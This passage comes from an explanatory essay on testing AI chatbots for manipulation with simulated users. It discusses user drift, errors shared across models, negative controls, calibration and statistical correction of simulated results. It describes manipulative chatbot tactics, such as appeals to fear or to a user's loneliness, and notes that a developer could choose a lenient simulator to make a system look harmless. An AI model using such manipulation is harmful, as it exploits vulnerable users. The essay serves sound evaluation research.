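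Emotion does not always persuade people, however. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) reports that changing the emotional intensity of an argument left people's judgement of it unchanged in over half of cases, although emotion strengthened arguments more often than it weakened them. In the DeepMind trials, appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less belief change. The models also overestimated the effect of replies that combined credibility with emotion, which persuaded 42.9 per cent of the posters and 49.1 per cent of the simulated ones. A simulator might therefore exaggerate the effect of an assistant that poses as a worried doctor. Given these uncertainties, a tester who wants to know whether a system plays on fear should look for such appeals in the transcripts, where they can be found whether or not the simulated person is frightened.

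### From belief to action

A manipulative system usually tries to get people to do something, such as buy a product or share a post. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared real and simulated answers to three surveys about false claims, two from the United States and one from South Korea, with 1,571 respondents in total. Respondents had rated how much they believed each claim, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and how willing they were to share it. The researchers gave several language models information about each respondent's demographics, attitudes, habits and the people they talked to, then asked the models the same questions.

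The surveys show how closely belief and action go together, though they did not measure belief change. The correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.34 to 0.61 among real respondents, depending on the survey, and 0.75 to 0.96 among simulated ones. People share things they doubt, for amusement or to signal which side they are on, and keep quiet about things they believe. Costello and colleagues found a gap between belief and action when a model argued for a conspiracy theory, and a simulator like Choi and colleagues' would probably not have reproduced it.

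Simulated respondents were also much too predictable. The profiles explained between 4 and 23 per cent of the variation in real answers, but between 58 and 86 per cent in simulated ones. The simulated answers depended heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and hardly at all on a respondent's social circle, though both helped to predict real people's answers. A tester who writes "distrusts scientists" into a persona may therefore get a simulated respondent who is far more consistently gullible than most people who distrust scientists.

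### Errors that models share

Models can agree on errors that people do not make, so trusting the results on which several models agree may not prevent mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' study, the kappa between any two models was between 0.19 and 0.55, and even the two least similar models agreed with each other more than any model agreed with the posters. This is partly expected, because the models all judged the same text without knowing the posters, but it makes their agreement poor evidence of how the posters reacted.

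Different models make similar mistakes in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so switching to them may not make the simulators' errors more independent.

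Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, estimated how much of their error language models share when they simulate opinion surveys. Six models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and 58 per cent of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Averaging the models' answers cannot remove this shared error. But about two thirds of it was the same in every country, so that portion disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's.

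The same arithmetic would help testers compare two AI systems if the simulators misjudge both systems by the same amount. But if every simulator responds too weakly to fear and only one system appeals to fear, the error remains in the comparison, and all the simulators could produce the same wrong ranking.

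## Why two identical simulated users can become different people during a test

Subtracting one system's result from another's cancels a simulator's errors only if the same sort of people talked to both systems. In a randomised trial, people already have their savings, loneliness and suspicion of salesmen when they are randomly assigned to a chatbot. With enough people, the two groups are therefore alike, even in traits that nobody measured.

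A simulated user starts a test with only the traits in its prompt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible as the game goes on. Similarly, a prompt describing a 45-year-old woman fits many different women, and each message, including those from the tested system, narrows the range. If the tested system says "I know how lonely you've been", a real person who isn't lonely will find the remark odd, but a language model may treat it as information about its character and go on to play someone lonely.

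In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin and colleagues at Google call this user drift. Let L be the stated persona, A the condition (here, which chatbot the user meets) and X all the traits that the persona leaves out. In a trial, the unstated traits of people who fit L have the same distribution in every condition:

P(X | L)

In a simulation, the distribution can depend on the condition, even if both simulated users started from the same prompt:

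P(X | A, L)

Suppose that trusting users move 10 points and sceptical users 2, whichever chatbot they meet, and that the persona doesn't mention trust. Chatbot A's conversations evoke 50 per cent trusting users and chatbot B's evoke 70 per cent. The average belief changes are then

A: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0

B: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

Chatbot B looks 1.6 points more manipulative, although both chatbots have the same effect on any given person. Running more simulated users would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

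Drift can also hide a real difference. Suppose B moves everybody 1.6 points further than A does, but is so pushy that only 30 per cent of its simulated users become trusting. Its average is 0.3 × 11.6 + 0.7 × 3.6 = 6.0, the same as A's.

Lin and colleagues express the error as

true effect = observed difference − drift bias

The drift bias is how much the result would change if the chatbot stayed the same and only the users changed, averaged over the two chatbots. In the first example it is 1.6 points, which leaves a true effect of zero. A tester can't calculate the bias from an ordinary simulation, because doing so would require showing chatbot A to the users that chatbot B evokes.

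Drift undermines comparisons and effect sizes, but a transcript can still show that manipulation occurs.

### Prices that changed the shopper

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, described the same problem in simulated shopping. They had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery and household products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. At higher prices, the simulated customer also said it had paid more for the product last time, gave a higher price for a competing brand and gave a later expiry date. In a real experiment, changing the current price cannot change what a customer paid in the past.

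The results were also implausible. The 991 real participants were less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated customers' purchases first rose with the price and then fell. This pattern held even without the zero price, which is rare enough in real shops that it could skew a model's responses.

Gui and Toubia trace the error to an ambiguous question. "Would you buy this at $8?" can mean "What happens if somebody sets the price at $8?" or "What do customers do in places where it costs $8?" Places with high prices also tend to have more expensive competitors and different customers. Language models learn mostly from records of what customers do at existing prices, so they tend to answer the second question even when an experiment is meant to answer the first.

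As a conversation proceeds, the model playing the simulated user also reads its own earlier messages. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) showed that models of this type can mistake their own actions for evidence about the task they are in. A simulated user that happens to write one trusting reply may therefore become more trusting afterwards, and a small early difference between two chatbots could grow over ten turns.

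### Checking traits that no chatbot could change

Epidemiologists check for hidden differences between groups with a negative control outcome, which is something that the treatment cannot cause but the suspected bias would affect (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* gives an example. Older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often during the flu season than those who weren't vaccinated, but the gap was virtually the same before the season began. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu admissions when no flu is circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to start with.

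Lin and colleagues apply this to simulated users by asking them about traits such as race and citizenship after they have met one condition or the other. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the main answer. Then they compare the answers by total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ<sub>z</sub> |P(z | A) − P(z | B)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the two conditions give identical distributions and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the two-chatbot example, the distance for trust is ½ (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|) = 0.2. Multiplying this by the 8-point gap between trusting and sceptical users gives the false difference of 1.6.

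The researchers looked for drift in two kinds of test. In the first, simulated Americans read a statement arguing that border enforcement should be either tougher or a lower priority, and then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. The second is closer to a manipulation test. A chatbot was told to be either positive or negative about a book or film and discussed it with the simulated user for several turns. The user then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

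Six models played the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played 100 personas 30 times in both conditions, except Gemini, which played 10 personas five times.

Before any correction, the simulated populations differed substantially between conditions in the survey and in the conversations about both books and films. In the conversations, drift varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B hardly drifted when the subject was films, and Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring who would be having such a conversation. If so, using a stronger model could increase drift. But in the survey, Gemma 3 4B drifted more than any other model, so the evidence is mixed.

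A small distance between conditions is reassuring only if the measured trait is closely related to the one that matters. Suppose that 40 per cent of trusting users and 60 per cent of sceptical ones have a degree. When the share of trusting users rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the share with a degree only falls from 50 to 46 per cent. The distance is 0.04, a fifth of the distance for trust, and a tester could easily dismiss it as noise. Something like this may have happened in the book test, where demographic traits barely differed between conditions for some models, but the measured effect kept changing as the researchers added details to the personas.

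Negative controls can also give false alarms. In the survey, Lin and colleagues also used opinions on other issues as negative controls, including the priority of dealing with terrorism. One of the statements about immigration mentioned national security, which could change a real person's answer about terrorism, so a difference in that answer doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated person had changed. *Negative controls* adds that even large opposing biases can cancel out and leave no visible difference.

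### Adding traits to the persona

The obvious remedy is to specify the traits that might drift. If the tester decides which users are trusting and which are sceptical, and gives both chatbots the same mix, the two averages in the example are equal.

Lin and colleagues do this in rounds. They ask the simulated users for more details about themselves, add a few of the answers to the persona in both conditions, rerun the test and check the distance. In the survey, this reduced drift over the rounds. In the conversations, it also reduced drift for many combinations of model and subject, though GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved.

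Several models drifted more in the survey after the researchers added region, income, education and marital status to the personas, the details testers usually include. Drift fell once they added religion, and fell further when they added answers to questions about the survey's subject, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. A tester comparing sales chatbots would probably gain more from specifying a customer's past experience with salespeople than from adding a home state and a job title.

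The measured effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that drift had been distorting them. That is plausible, since the distances were mostly falling too. But stating a trait can also change how a simulated user makes the decision, which would change the measured effect as well.

Gui and Toubia found a clear case of this with Coca-Cola. To keep a competing brand's price constant, they told the simulated customers that it cost $8.26. The customers then based their decision entirely on that price, buying Coca-Cola at any price up to $8.26 and never above it. Real shoppers often don't notice what the competitor costs, and many would pay a little more for the brand they like.

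They also measured how prediction error changed as they added details to the persona, using real people's answers to the same pricing questions. With 14 demographic details, the predicted share of buyers was wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. The researchers then added other traits, such as attitudes to risk, numeracy and environmental views, and the error rose to 20.3 points with 25 details. With all 30 details it was 19.3 points, so about three quarters of the improvement was lost. They tried only one order, so it isn't clear whether the number of details or particular details raised the error.

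### Users with no strong feelings

People with no particular leaning on the trait a tester wants to hold fixed are hard to simulate. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed simulated users from cautious to fond of risk and checked whether unrelated choices also changed, such as the choice between a bright orange phone case and a grey one. They tested five openly available models on 477 invented situations and counted a choice as shifted if the total variation distance exceeded 0.15.

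When the persona included a clear preference, such as for muted colours, at most 3.6 per cent of situations showed a shift. When it specified that the user had no preference, 37.7 to 76.3 per cent did, depending on the model. With detailed life stories, 40.5 to 71.1 per cent of situations still showed a shift.

The models often reported the persona correctly while their choices drifted. In 515 of 800 tests in a second set of questions, the models reported the stated preference, or lack of one, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, but their choices still shifted. This is a problem for any check that relies on asking simulated users about themselves, because two groups could give the same answers about how trusting they are and still behave differently when a chatbot pressures them.

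In a simulated investment decision, the drift distorted the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Users chose between a volatile fund and a stable one after reading that the brochure colours were random. A taste for risk raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the stable fund's was muted, but by 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. Three of the five models produced this gap, and the other two showed little or none.

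Ren and colleagues also intervened inside the models, blocking them from reading the description of the user's attitude to risk while they compared the options. This reduced drift by 72 to 88 per cent, but it also removed nearly all of the effect that the attitude was supposed to have on investment-style choices. The drift and the intended effect evidently share a pathway, so a simple technical fix looks unlikely. The experiments varied the persona and not the chatbot, so the percentages do not measure how much users would drift in a manipulation test. The results do suggest that writing "neither especially trusting nor suspicious" into a persona may not hold trust constant.

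Gui and Toubia also propose telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explained that the price was random and that the customer saw only one. It reduced prediction errors by between 1 and more than 60 per cent across a range of GPT models. The prompt also asked the model to predict the customer's behaviour as an expert instead of playing the customer, which may account for some of the improvement. A tester could likewise tell a simulator that the chatbot was chosen at random and that the choice reveals nothing about the user. It is uncertain whether this would keep working over a long conversation, because each new message gives the model more evidence from which to infer a character.

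### Why manipulative chatbots are a hard case

Two identical simulated users are especially likely to drift apart when one talks to a manipulative chatbot and the other to a neutral one, because the people who take part in manipulative conversations in the world the model learned from are not a random sample. Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the absurdity of scam emails helps the scammer, because most people delete them and those who reply are mostly gullible. Someone in a text who is still answering a scammer after five messages is therefore probably gullible, and a model that has learned this may make its simulated user gullible too. It has no such reason to make the user gullible in a neutral conversation about refunds.

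The drift could also make manipulation look less effective. Warnings about fraud and stories in which the victim sees through the trick are common too, so crude pressure may lead a model to play a wary customer.

Manipulative chatbots also tend to talk about the traits that matter most, such as the user's money worries or loneliness, because that is how the manipulation works. Mentioning them may give the simulated user those traits. Race and citizenship are poor checks for this change. Asking the user afterwards how trusting they feel isn't a valid check either, since talking to a manipulator could change a real person's trust. Questions about the past are safer, such as whether the user has ever lost money to a scam, or lived alone before the conversation began. No chatbot can change the true answers to these questions, and those answers are related to how vulnerable someone is.

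Chen's sales conversations show that simulators can be accurate about reactions to neutral messages but wrong about reactions to pressure. After a neutral question from the sales agent, 3.5 per cent of real customers and 4.7 per cent of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3 and 75.2 per cent. This doesn't prove that the simulated customers had drifted, because a model could also be wrong about how an unchanged customer reacts, apart from any difference in how real and simulated customers write. Whatever its cause, a comparison with a neutral agent would not remove the error.

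A general instruction to be less cooperative does not fix this. When Chen told the simulator that customers might be bored or impatient, it matched the people who never bought much more closely but made the eventual buyers too reluctant. The gap between its errors for the two groups barely changed.

Simulators with an explicit belief state, like the Bayesian networks that Moore and colleagues use, offer some protection against drift because the tester can fix in advance how strongly each belief responds to evidence. The language model that interprets the messages and writes the replies can still drift, so the tester would need to check it separately.

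## Calibration: fitting a simulator to people and correcting its results

When setting how strongly a simulated user's beliefs respond to evidence, the obvious choice is the value that makes simulated users behave as real people did. Agent-based modellers call this calibration. Another approach, statistical correction, leaves the simulator unchanged and uses a sample of real people to estimate and remove the error in its answers. Both approaches need human data. Statistical correction comes with a guarantee, but only for the situation the sampled people were in. A calibrated simulator can also make predictions about new situations, though nothing guarantees that they are right.

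### Fitting the settings to data

Calibration starts with summary statistics, a few numbers that describe what people did, such as their average belief change and the share whose beliefs stayed the same. The modeller chooses values for the simulation's adjustable settings, runs it, measures how far its statistics are from the human ones, and repeats this with new values until the distance stops shrinking. The modeller then tests the fitted model on data held back from the fitting, because a model can match the data it was fitted to and still fail to predict other data.

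In *Model Capacity Frontier*, Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) fitted a model of about 12,300 people leaving a university graduation ceremony in a stadium. The model's settings included walking speed and the delay before people left. They filmed the real crowd in 2025 and 2026 and measured the model's errors in how many people were in one part of the stadium over time, where they were, and which way they walked.

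They took two precautions that would also suit a manipulation test. First, they limited each setting to a range they could justify independently of the fit. Average walking speed, for example, had to be between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second, so the model could not match the data by making people walk implausibly fast. Second, they scored each combination of settings on whichever of the two years it matched less well, so that it could not score well by reproducing chance features of one ceremony. Fitting the model to one year and predicting the other would have been stricter.

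The simulated method of moments combines several errors into one score. ("Moments" here are averages calculated from the data.) In a simple version, the score for a set of settings θ is

D(θ) = Σ<sub>k</sub> [(s<sub>k</sub>(θ) − h<sub>k</sub>) / e<sub>k</sub>]²

where s<sub>k</sub> is a simulated statistic, h<sub>k</sub> is the human one and e<sub>k</sub> is the standard error of the human one. Suppose 400 people moved 8 points on average, with a standard error of 0.75, and 55 per cent of them did not move, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If one choice of settings gives 9.5 points and 50 per cent, its score is (1.5/0.75)² + (5/2.5)² = 8. If another gives 8.75 points and 45 per cent, its score is 1 + 16 = 17. The modeller prefers the first, although its average is further off, and keeps searching for a lower score. There must be at least as many statistics as settings, or many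 combinations will fit equally well.

Approximate Bayesian computation produces a collection of settings instead of a single best one. The modeller states in advance which settings are plausible, draws thousands of combinations at random from them, simulates each one, and keeps those whose statistics are close enough to the human ones. The spread of the kept combinations shows how uncertain the settings remain. If they all predict a similar effect for a longer conversation, the prediction is fairly safe as long as the model has the right structure. Otherwise, the modeller should report the whole range of predictions.

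### The settings of a language-model simulator

The adjustable settings of a language-model simulator include the prompt, the mix of personas, the model itself and the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. A tester can search over the temperature and the persona mix, much as Zhao and colleagues searched over walking speeds, because both are numbers. The prompt and the model are harder to search over. For example, no prompt lies halfway between "you are a sceptical customer" and "you have been cheated before". A small change of wording can also have a large effect, as Chen and colleagues found when they asked models to judge arguments as outside observers.

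Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show how far such choices can change a result. They had five models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model, and then estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns. The size and even the direction of the relationship depended on the combination of model and prompt.

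A tester also can't easily see why a prompt works. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) points out that a modeller who writes explicit rules can vary one assumption at a time and see what changes, whereas a language model's decisions are hard to trace. The search is also expensive. If one random combination in 1,000 fits and the tester wants 200 that do, the simulator has to run 200,000 times. With 400 simulated users in each run, that is 80 million conversations. A simulator with hand-written rules might get through that many overnight, but few testers could afford to run them with a language model.

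A tester who can try any number of prompts will also find some that match the human data by luck. Larooij and Törnberg cite John von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant, and a prompt offers far more freedom than four parameters.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model itself by training it further on human answers. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested this on two field experiments on ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They trained four openly available models on a pilot sample of one fifth of each experiment, then compared the models' predictions with results from the three fifths they had held back.

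In both experiments, most of the predicted vaccination rates were within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted treatment effects were no more accurate than much simpler forecasts. In the held-back Swedish data, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The tuned models predicted between 1.6 and 2.8 points, close to the 1.6-point difference in the pilot data they were tuned on. Across the five Swedish treatments, their typical error was between 2.3 and 3.0 points. Forecasting no effect for any treatment gave an error of 2.3 points, and reusing the pilot's estimates gave 1.7.

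These comparisons show that matching the average answer in each group is a poor test of calibration. A simulator of belief change could likewise match people's final ratings and still be wrong about how much the chatbot affected those ratings. The models may still have learned something about the treatments, because sampling noise in the held-back data could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points.

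In Ghana, the models mostly learned which of the pilot's villages had high vaccination rates. In the pilot, a small cash payment appeared to raise vaccination by 22.4 points, but the models predicted an effect of 1.8 to 6.6 points for people in the held-back villages, where the real effect was 13.3. If the researchers had held back people at random instead of whole villages, the models could have used the village names and looked much more accurate. To predict the effect of a new chatbot, a tester should hold back all the data on one chatbot, not a random sample of people from every chatbot's conversations.

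### Different simulators that fit the same data

Even a perfect fit may not settle which simulator is right. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot have moved 8 points after four turns. In simulator A, users move 2 points per turn without limit. In simulator B, they move quickly at first and then level off, so that after t turns they have moved

8.5(1 − e<sup>−0.7t</sup>)

points. At each turn, B's users cover about half of the remaining distance to 8.5.

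| Turns | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 8.5 |

Both simulators fit the human result, but for a 20-turn conversation one predicts 40 points and the other 8.5. Modellers call this equifinality, meaning that different models or settings fit the same data equally well. Larooij and Törnberg make the same point about agent-based models in general, which can show that a mechanism could produce a pattern but not that it did.

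A larger sample would hardly help, because the two predictions for turn four differ by less than 0.02 points. If individual belief changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, telling the predictions apart would take about 3 million people. Asking 400 people for a rating after turn two would be enough, because the simulators differ by 2.4 points at that point. Pattern-oriented validation uses extra observations of this kind to narrow down the candidates.

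Equifinality also affects predictions about a different chatbot. Suppose the chatbot in the human trial gives four explanations and four compliments, and people move 8 points. In one simulator, users might move 2 points for each explanation and ignore compliments, while in another they do the reverse. Both simulators match the trial result, but for a new chatbot that gives eight compliments and no explanations, the first predicts no effect and the second predicts 16 points. A developer who had calibrated only one of them would see no sign that its prediction was in doubt.

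### Using simulated answers without correction

Researchers who find that a simulator matches people on one set of questions often trust its answers to other questions. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They consider it useful for exploration, such as choosing which experiments to run on people, but not for confirming a claim about people. To confirm a claim, they recommend correcting the simulator's results statistically. They call this statistical calibration, although it does not change the simulator's settings.

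Drawing on the framework of Ludwig and colleagues, they give two conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones without adjustment. The first is no training leakage, meaning the model was not trained on the material the researcher uses to test it. Otherwise, its accuracy on that material may overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Developers rarely publish their training data, so this is hard to check. In Batistoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4o without fine-tuning estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points. That matches the published result for the whole experiment, not the 4.7 points in the held-back part. The model was trained after the result came out, so it may have learned the figure. Ludwig and colleagues also found that telling a model to ignore information after a certain date does not reliably solve this problem.

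The other condition is that the simulated answers preserve the moment conditions. A moment condition is an average that equals zero when an estimate is right. For a population mean μ, it is

E[Y − μ] = 0

where Y is a person's answer and E is the average over the population. Replacing people's answers with simulated ones must leave this average at zero, so the simulator's errors have to cancel out. To compare two chatbots, the tester needs the average error to be the same for both.

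A simulator's errors can be small and still cause a large bias relative to the effect being measured. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's answers are safe to use for every research question only if they reproduce the human measurements exactly. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who could show this would not need a simulator.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulated analysis in which a model's labels for documents were 90 per cent accurate. A regression using these labels produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time.

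An invented example shows how this can happen in a manipulation test. A judge model labels 1,000 conversations with lonely users and 1,000 with other users, and the tested system manipulated the user in 200 conversations in each group. The judge makes 100 errors in each group, so it is 90 per cent accurate in both. But its errors are all false alarms for lonely users and all misses for the others. It therefore labels 30 per cent of conversations with lonely users as manipulative, and 10 per cent of the rest. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and labelling more conversations would only make it look more certain.

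### Correcting an average

Statistical correction starts from an identity. If Y is a person's belief change and f is the simulator's prediction for that person, then

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The human average equals the simulated average plus the average difference between human and simulated answers. A tester can estimate E[f] cheaply from many simulated people and E[Y − f] from a smaller number of real ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. With N simulated people and n real ones, the estimate is

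(1/N) Σ f<sub>i</sub> + (1/n) Σ (Y<sub>j</sub> − f<sub>j</sub>)

Suppose 400 real people talk to a chatbot and move 8.0 points on average. The tester gives each of them a simulated counterpart with the same persona, and the counterparts move 12.4 points on average. Another 10,000 simulated people, with personas drawn from the same population, move 12.0 points on average. The real people moved 4.4 points less than their counterparts, so the tester subtracts 4.4 from 12.0 to get a corrected estimate of 7.6 points.

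The estimate is lower than the 8.0 points observed because the counterparts of these 400 people moved slightly more than simulated people in general. This suggests that the sample happened to include people slightly easier to persuade than average. The correction works even if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator exaggerated every belief change by 50 points, the differences would include that error too, and subtracting it would give the same answer. The correction also removes the average effect of user drift, even if the tester doesn't know that drift occurred.

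The variance of the estimate, the square of its standard error, is

σ<sub>f</sub>²/N + σ<sub>Y−f</sub>²/n

where σ<sub>f</sub> is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and σ<sub>Y−f</sub> is that of the differences. If real and simulated belief changes both have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 400 people alone give a standard error of 15/√400 = 0.75. With a correlation of 0.7 between people and their counterparts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.60. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.90, so the simulated people have made the estimate worse.

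Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by letting the data decide how much weight the simulation gets:

(average of Y) + λ × (average f over N − average f over n)

When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the real people, and when λ is 1, it is the one above. The variance is smallest at

λ = ρ (σ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>f</sub>) × N/(N + n)

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their counterparts'. Substituting this value into the variance gives

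(σ<sub>Y</sub>²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n))

The first factor is the variance from the real people alone, and the second can't exceed 1, so with the best λ the simulation never makes the estimate less precise. The tester has to estimate λ from the sample, which can slightly reduce the gain. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 gives λ = 0.29 and multiplies the variance by 0.913. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 438 real people (400/0.913).

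The table gives this equivalent number of people for the 400 real and 10,000 simulated ones.

| Correlation between people and counterparts | Full correction (λ = 1) | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 202 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 244 | 416 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 438 |
| 0.5 | 385 | 527 |
| 0.7 | 625 | 756 |
| 0.9 | 1,667 | 1,809 |

Adding more simulated people soon makes little difference. With a correlation of 0.3, an unlimited number of them would raise the figure only from 438 to 440.

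### How much human data the correction saves

The correlation in these formulas is across people, whereas the correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found is across the average effects of different treatments. A simulator could predict the average effect of every chatbot perfectly but completely fail to predict which people would move more than average, in which case it would not reduce the amount of human data needed. In Peng and colleagues' test of digital twins, the correlation across people was 0.20, which in the example would be equivalent to adding 16 participants.

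Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, measured the relevant correlation in 12 experiments from the *Twin-2K-500* data. They calculated it among people in the same condition because they wanted to correct the difference between two conditions. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260. In a framing experiment, the twins reproduced the human effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations against 0.76), but the correlation was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' effect was in the wrong direction. Those twins were still the most useful for correction, because the human sample can remove an average error but can't supply missing information about individuals.

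Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had recruited only 90 per cent of their planned participants, and checked whether the twins could make up for the missing participants. At the experiments' actual sizes, the twins failed to do so in all 500 attempts for each of the 12 experiments.

Other applications have done somewhat better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions. In Sweden, Batistoni and colleagues increased their effective sample size by up to 15 per cent, equivalent to adding about 250 participants to 1,657. However, an ordinary statistical model using four questions about attitudes to vaccination came within 3 percentage points of the best language model's gain in every condition. A tester who has asked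 participants how much they trust chatbots, for example, should check how much a simple regression on the answers helps before paying for 10,000 simulated conversations.

The Swedish data also show that simulating individual answers hides most of what a language model can predict about how people differ. The researchers had each model state the probability that a person would get vaccinated. When they replaced that probability with a yes or no drawn from it, as if a simulated person had answered, the fine-tuned models' average gain fell from 10 to 2 per cent. For belief change, a tester could reduce the noise from random draws by averaging many simulated conversations for each persona, but this would require more computation.

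Whatever the size of the gain, correction also protects against selective choice of simulator. Ludwig and colleagues note that researchers who can choose freely among prompts and models can keep trying until they get the result they want. A developer could pick a simulator whose users are hard to persuade and report that its system is harmless. With a human sample and a proper correction, every simulator gives an estimate of the same human quantity, and a poor choice only makes that estimate less precise.

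### Correcting a judge's labels

The same method can improve estimates of propensity, where the uncertain measurement is a judge model's verdict on a transcript. It may well save more work for these estimates. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for labelling text than for predicting behaviour, because people who read the same text tend to agree more than people who face the same choice.

Ludwig and colleagues tested correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained people had already sorted by subject. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, had language models label them all, and used the human labels for only 250 of them to correct the results. The uncorrected estimates of how a bill's subject related to facts about its sponsor were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone.

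Egami and colleagues developed a version that lets researchers choose some documents for human reading more often than others, as long as they know each document's chance of selection and it is never zero. For each document, they calculate

g + (R/π)(Y − g)

where g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person read the document and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of selection. They then analyse these values in place of the labels.

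Suppose a tester has 1,000 transcripts with lonely users and 9,000 with others. People read a random half of the first group and a random 1 per cent of the second. If the judge wrongly reports manipulation in a transcript that people read from the first group, that transcript's value is 1 + 2 × (0 − 1) = −1. For the same error in the second group, the value is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. These values are not meaningful for single transcripts, but they average out correctly because each transcript that people read also represents unread ones from its group. The tester gets a precise result for the group that matters most without distorting the overall rate. However, a few heavily weighted transcripts can make the overall rate noisy.

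The human labels have to be right, however. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) shows that if the people labelling the documents make systematic errors, the corrected result has the same errors. In its simulations, the usual 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value when the human labels were noisy. They contained it about 95 per cent of the time when the correction used only a random subset of labels that had gone through a further round of adjudication. Belief ratings that participants give to please the researchers cause a similar problem, because the correction makes simulated people match what participants said rather than what they believed.

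### Where a correction stops applying

The guarantee behind statistical correction assumes that the real people and the simulated personas come from the same population and interact with the same system in the same setting. Some versions can account for known differences between populations, but they require further assumptions.

Wang and colleagues estimated the models' errors among 1,056 Americans who had rated their own and the opposing political party, then used those estimates to correct simulated answers for a second group, 1,387 Americans from the *Twin-2K-500* data. Nobody had asked the second group these questions, so the researchers could not check whether the corrected answers were right and could only compare them with the first group's answers. For one model, Llama 4 Scout, given only each person's party, the correction increased the gap between the simulated answers and the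 first group's from 32.9 to 36.6 points.

The risk is greater when the system changes. In the example above, the simulator exaggerated the chatbot's effect by 4.4 points. If the developer then tests a new chatbot that frightens users, the simulated users might underreact to fear and move 6 points when real people would move 10. Applying the old correction would give 6 − 4.4 = 1.6 points, increasing the error from 4 points to 8.4. The developer could not detect this from the simulation, because the old human sample contains no reactions to the new chatbot.

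A trial also cannot be used to correct simulated results for people it excludes, such as the vulnerable people Sabour and colleagues left out, because they have no chance of being selected. Even a trial that admits everyone gives imprecise estimates for a small group. If 2 per cent of users are especially vulnerable, a sample of 400 will include about eight of them. With a standard deviation of 15 points, their average has a standard error of more than 5 points.

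A developer who combines calibration with correction needs separate people for each. The simulator will look more accurate for the people used to tune it than for anyone else, so a correction based on errors measured on them would be too small. Batistoni and colleagues used one fifth of each experiment for tuning and another fifth for correction.

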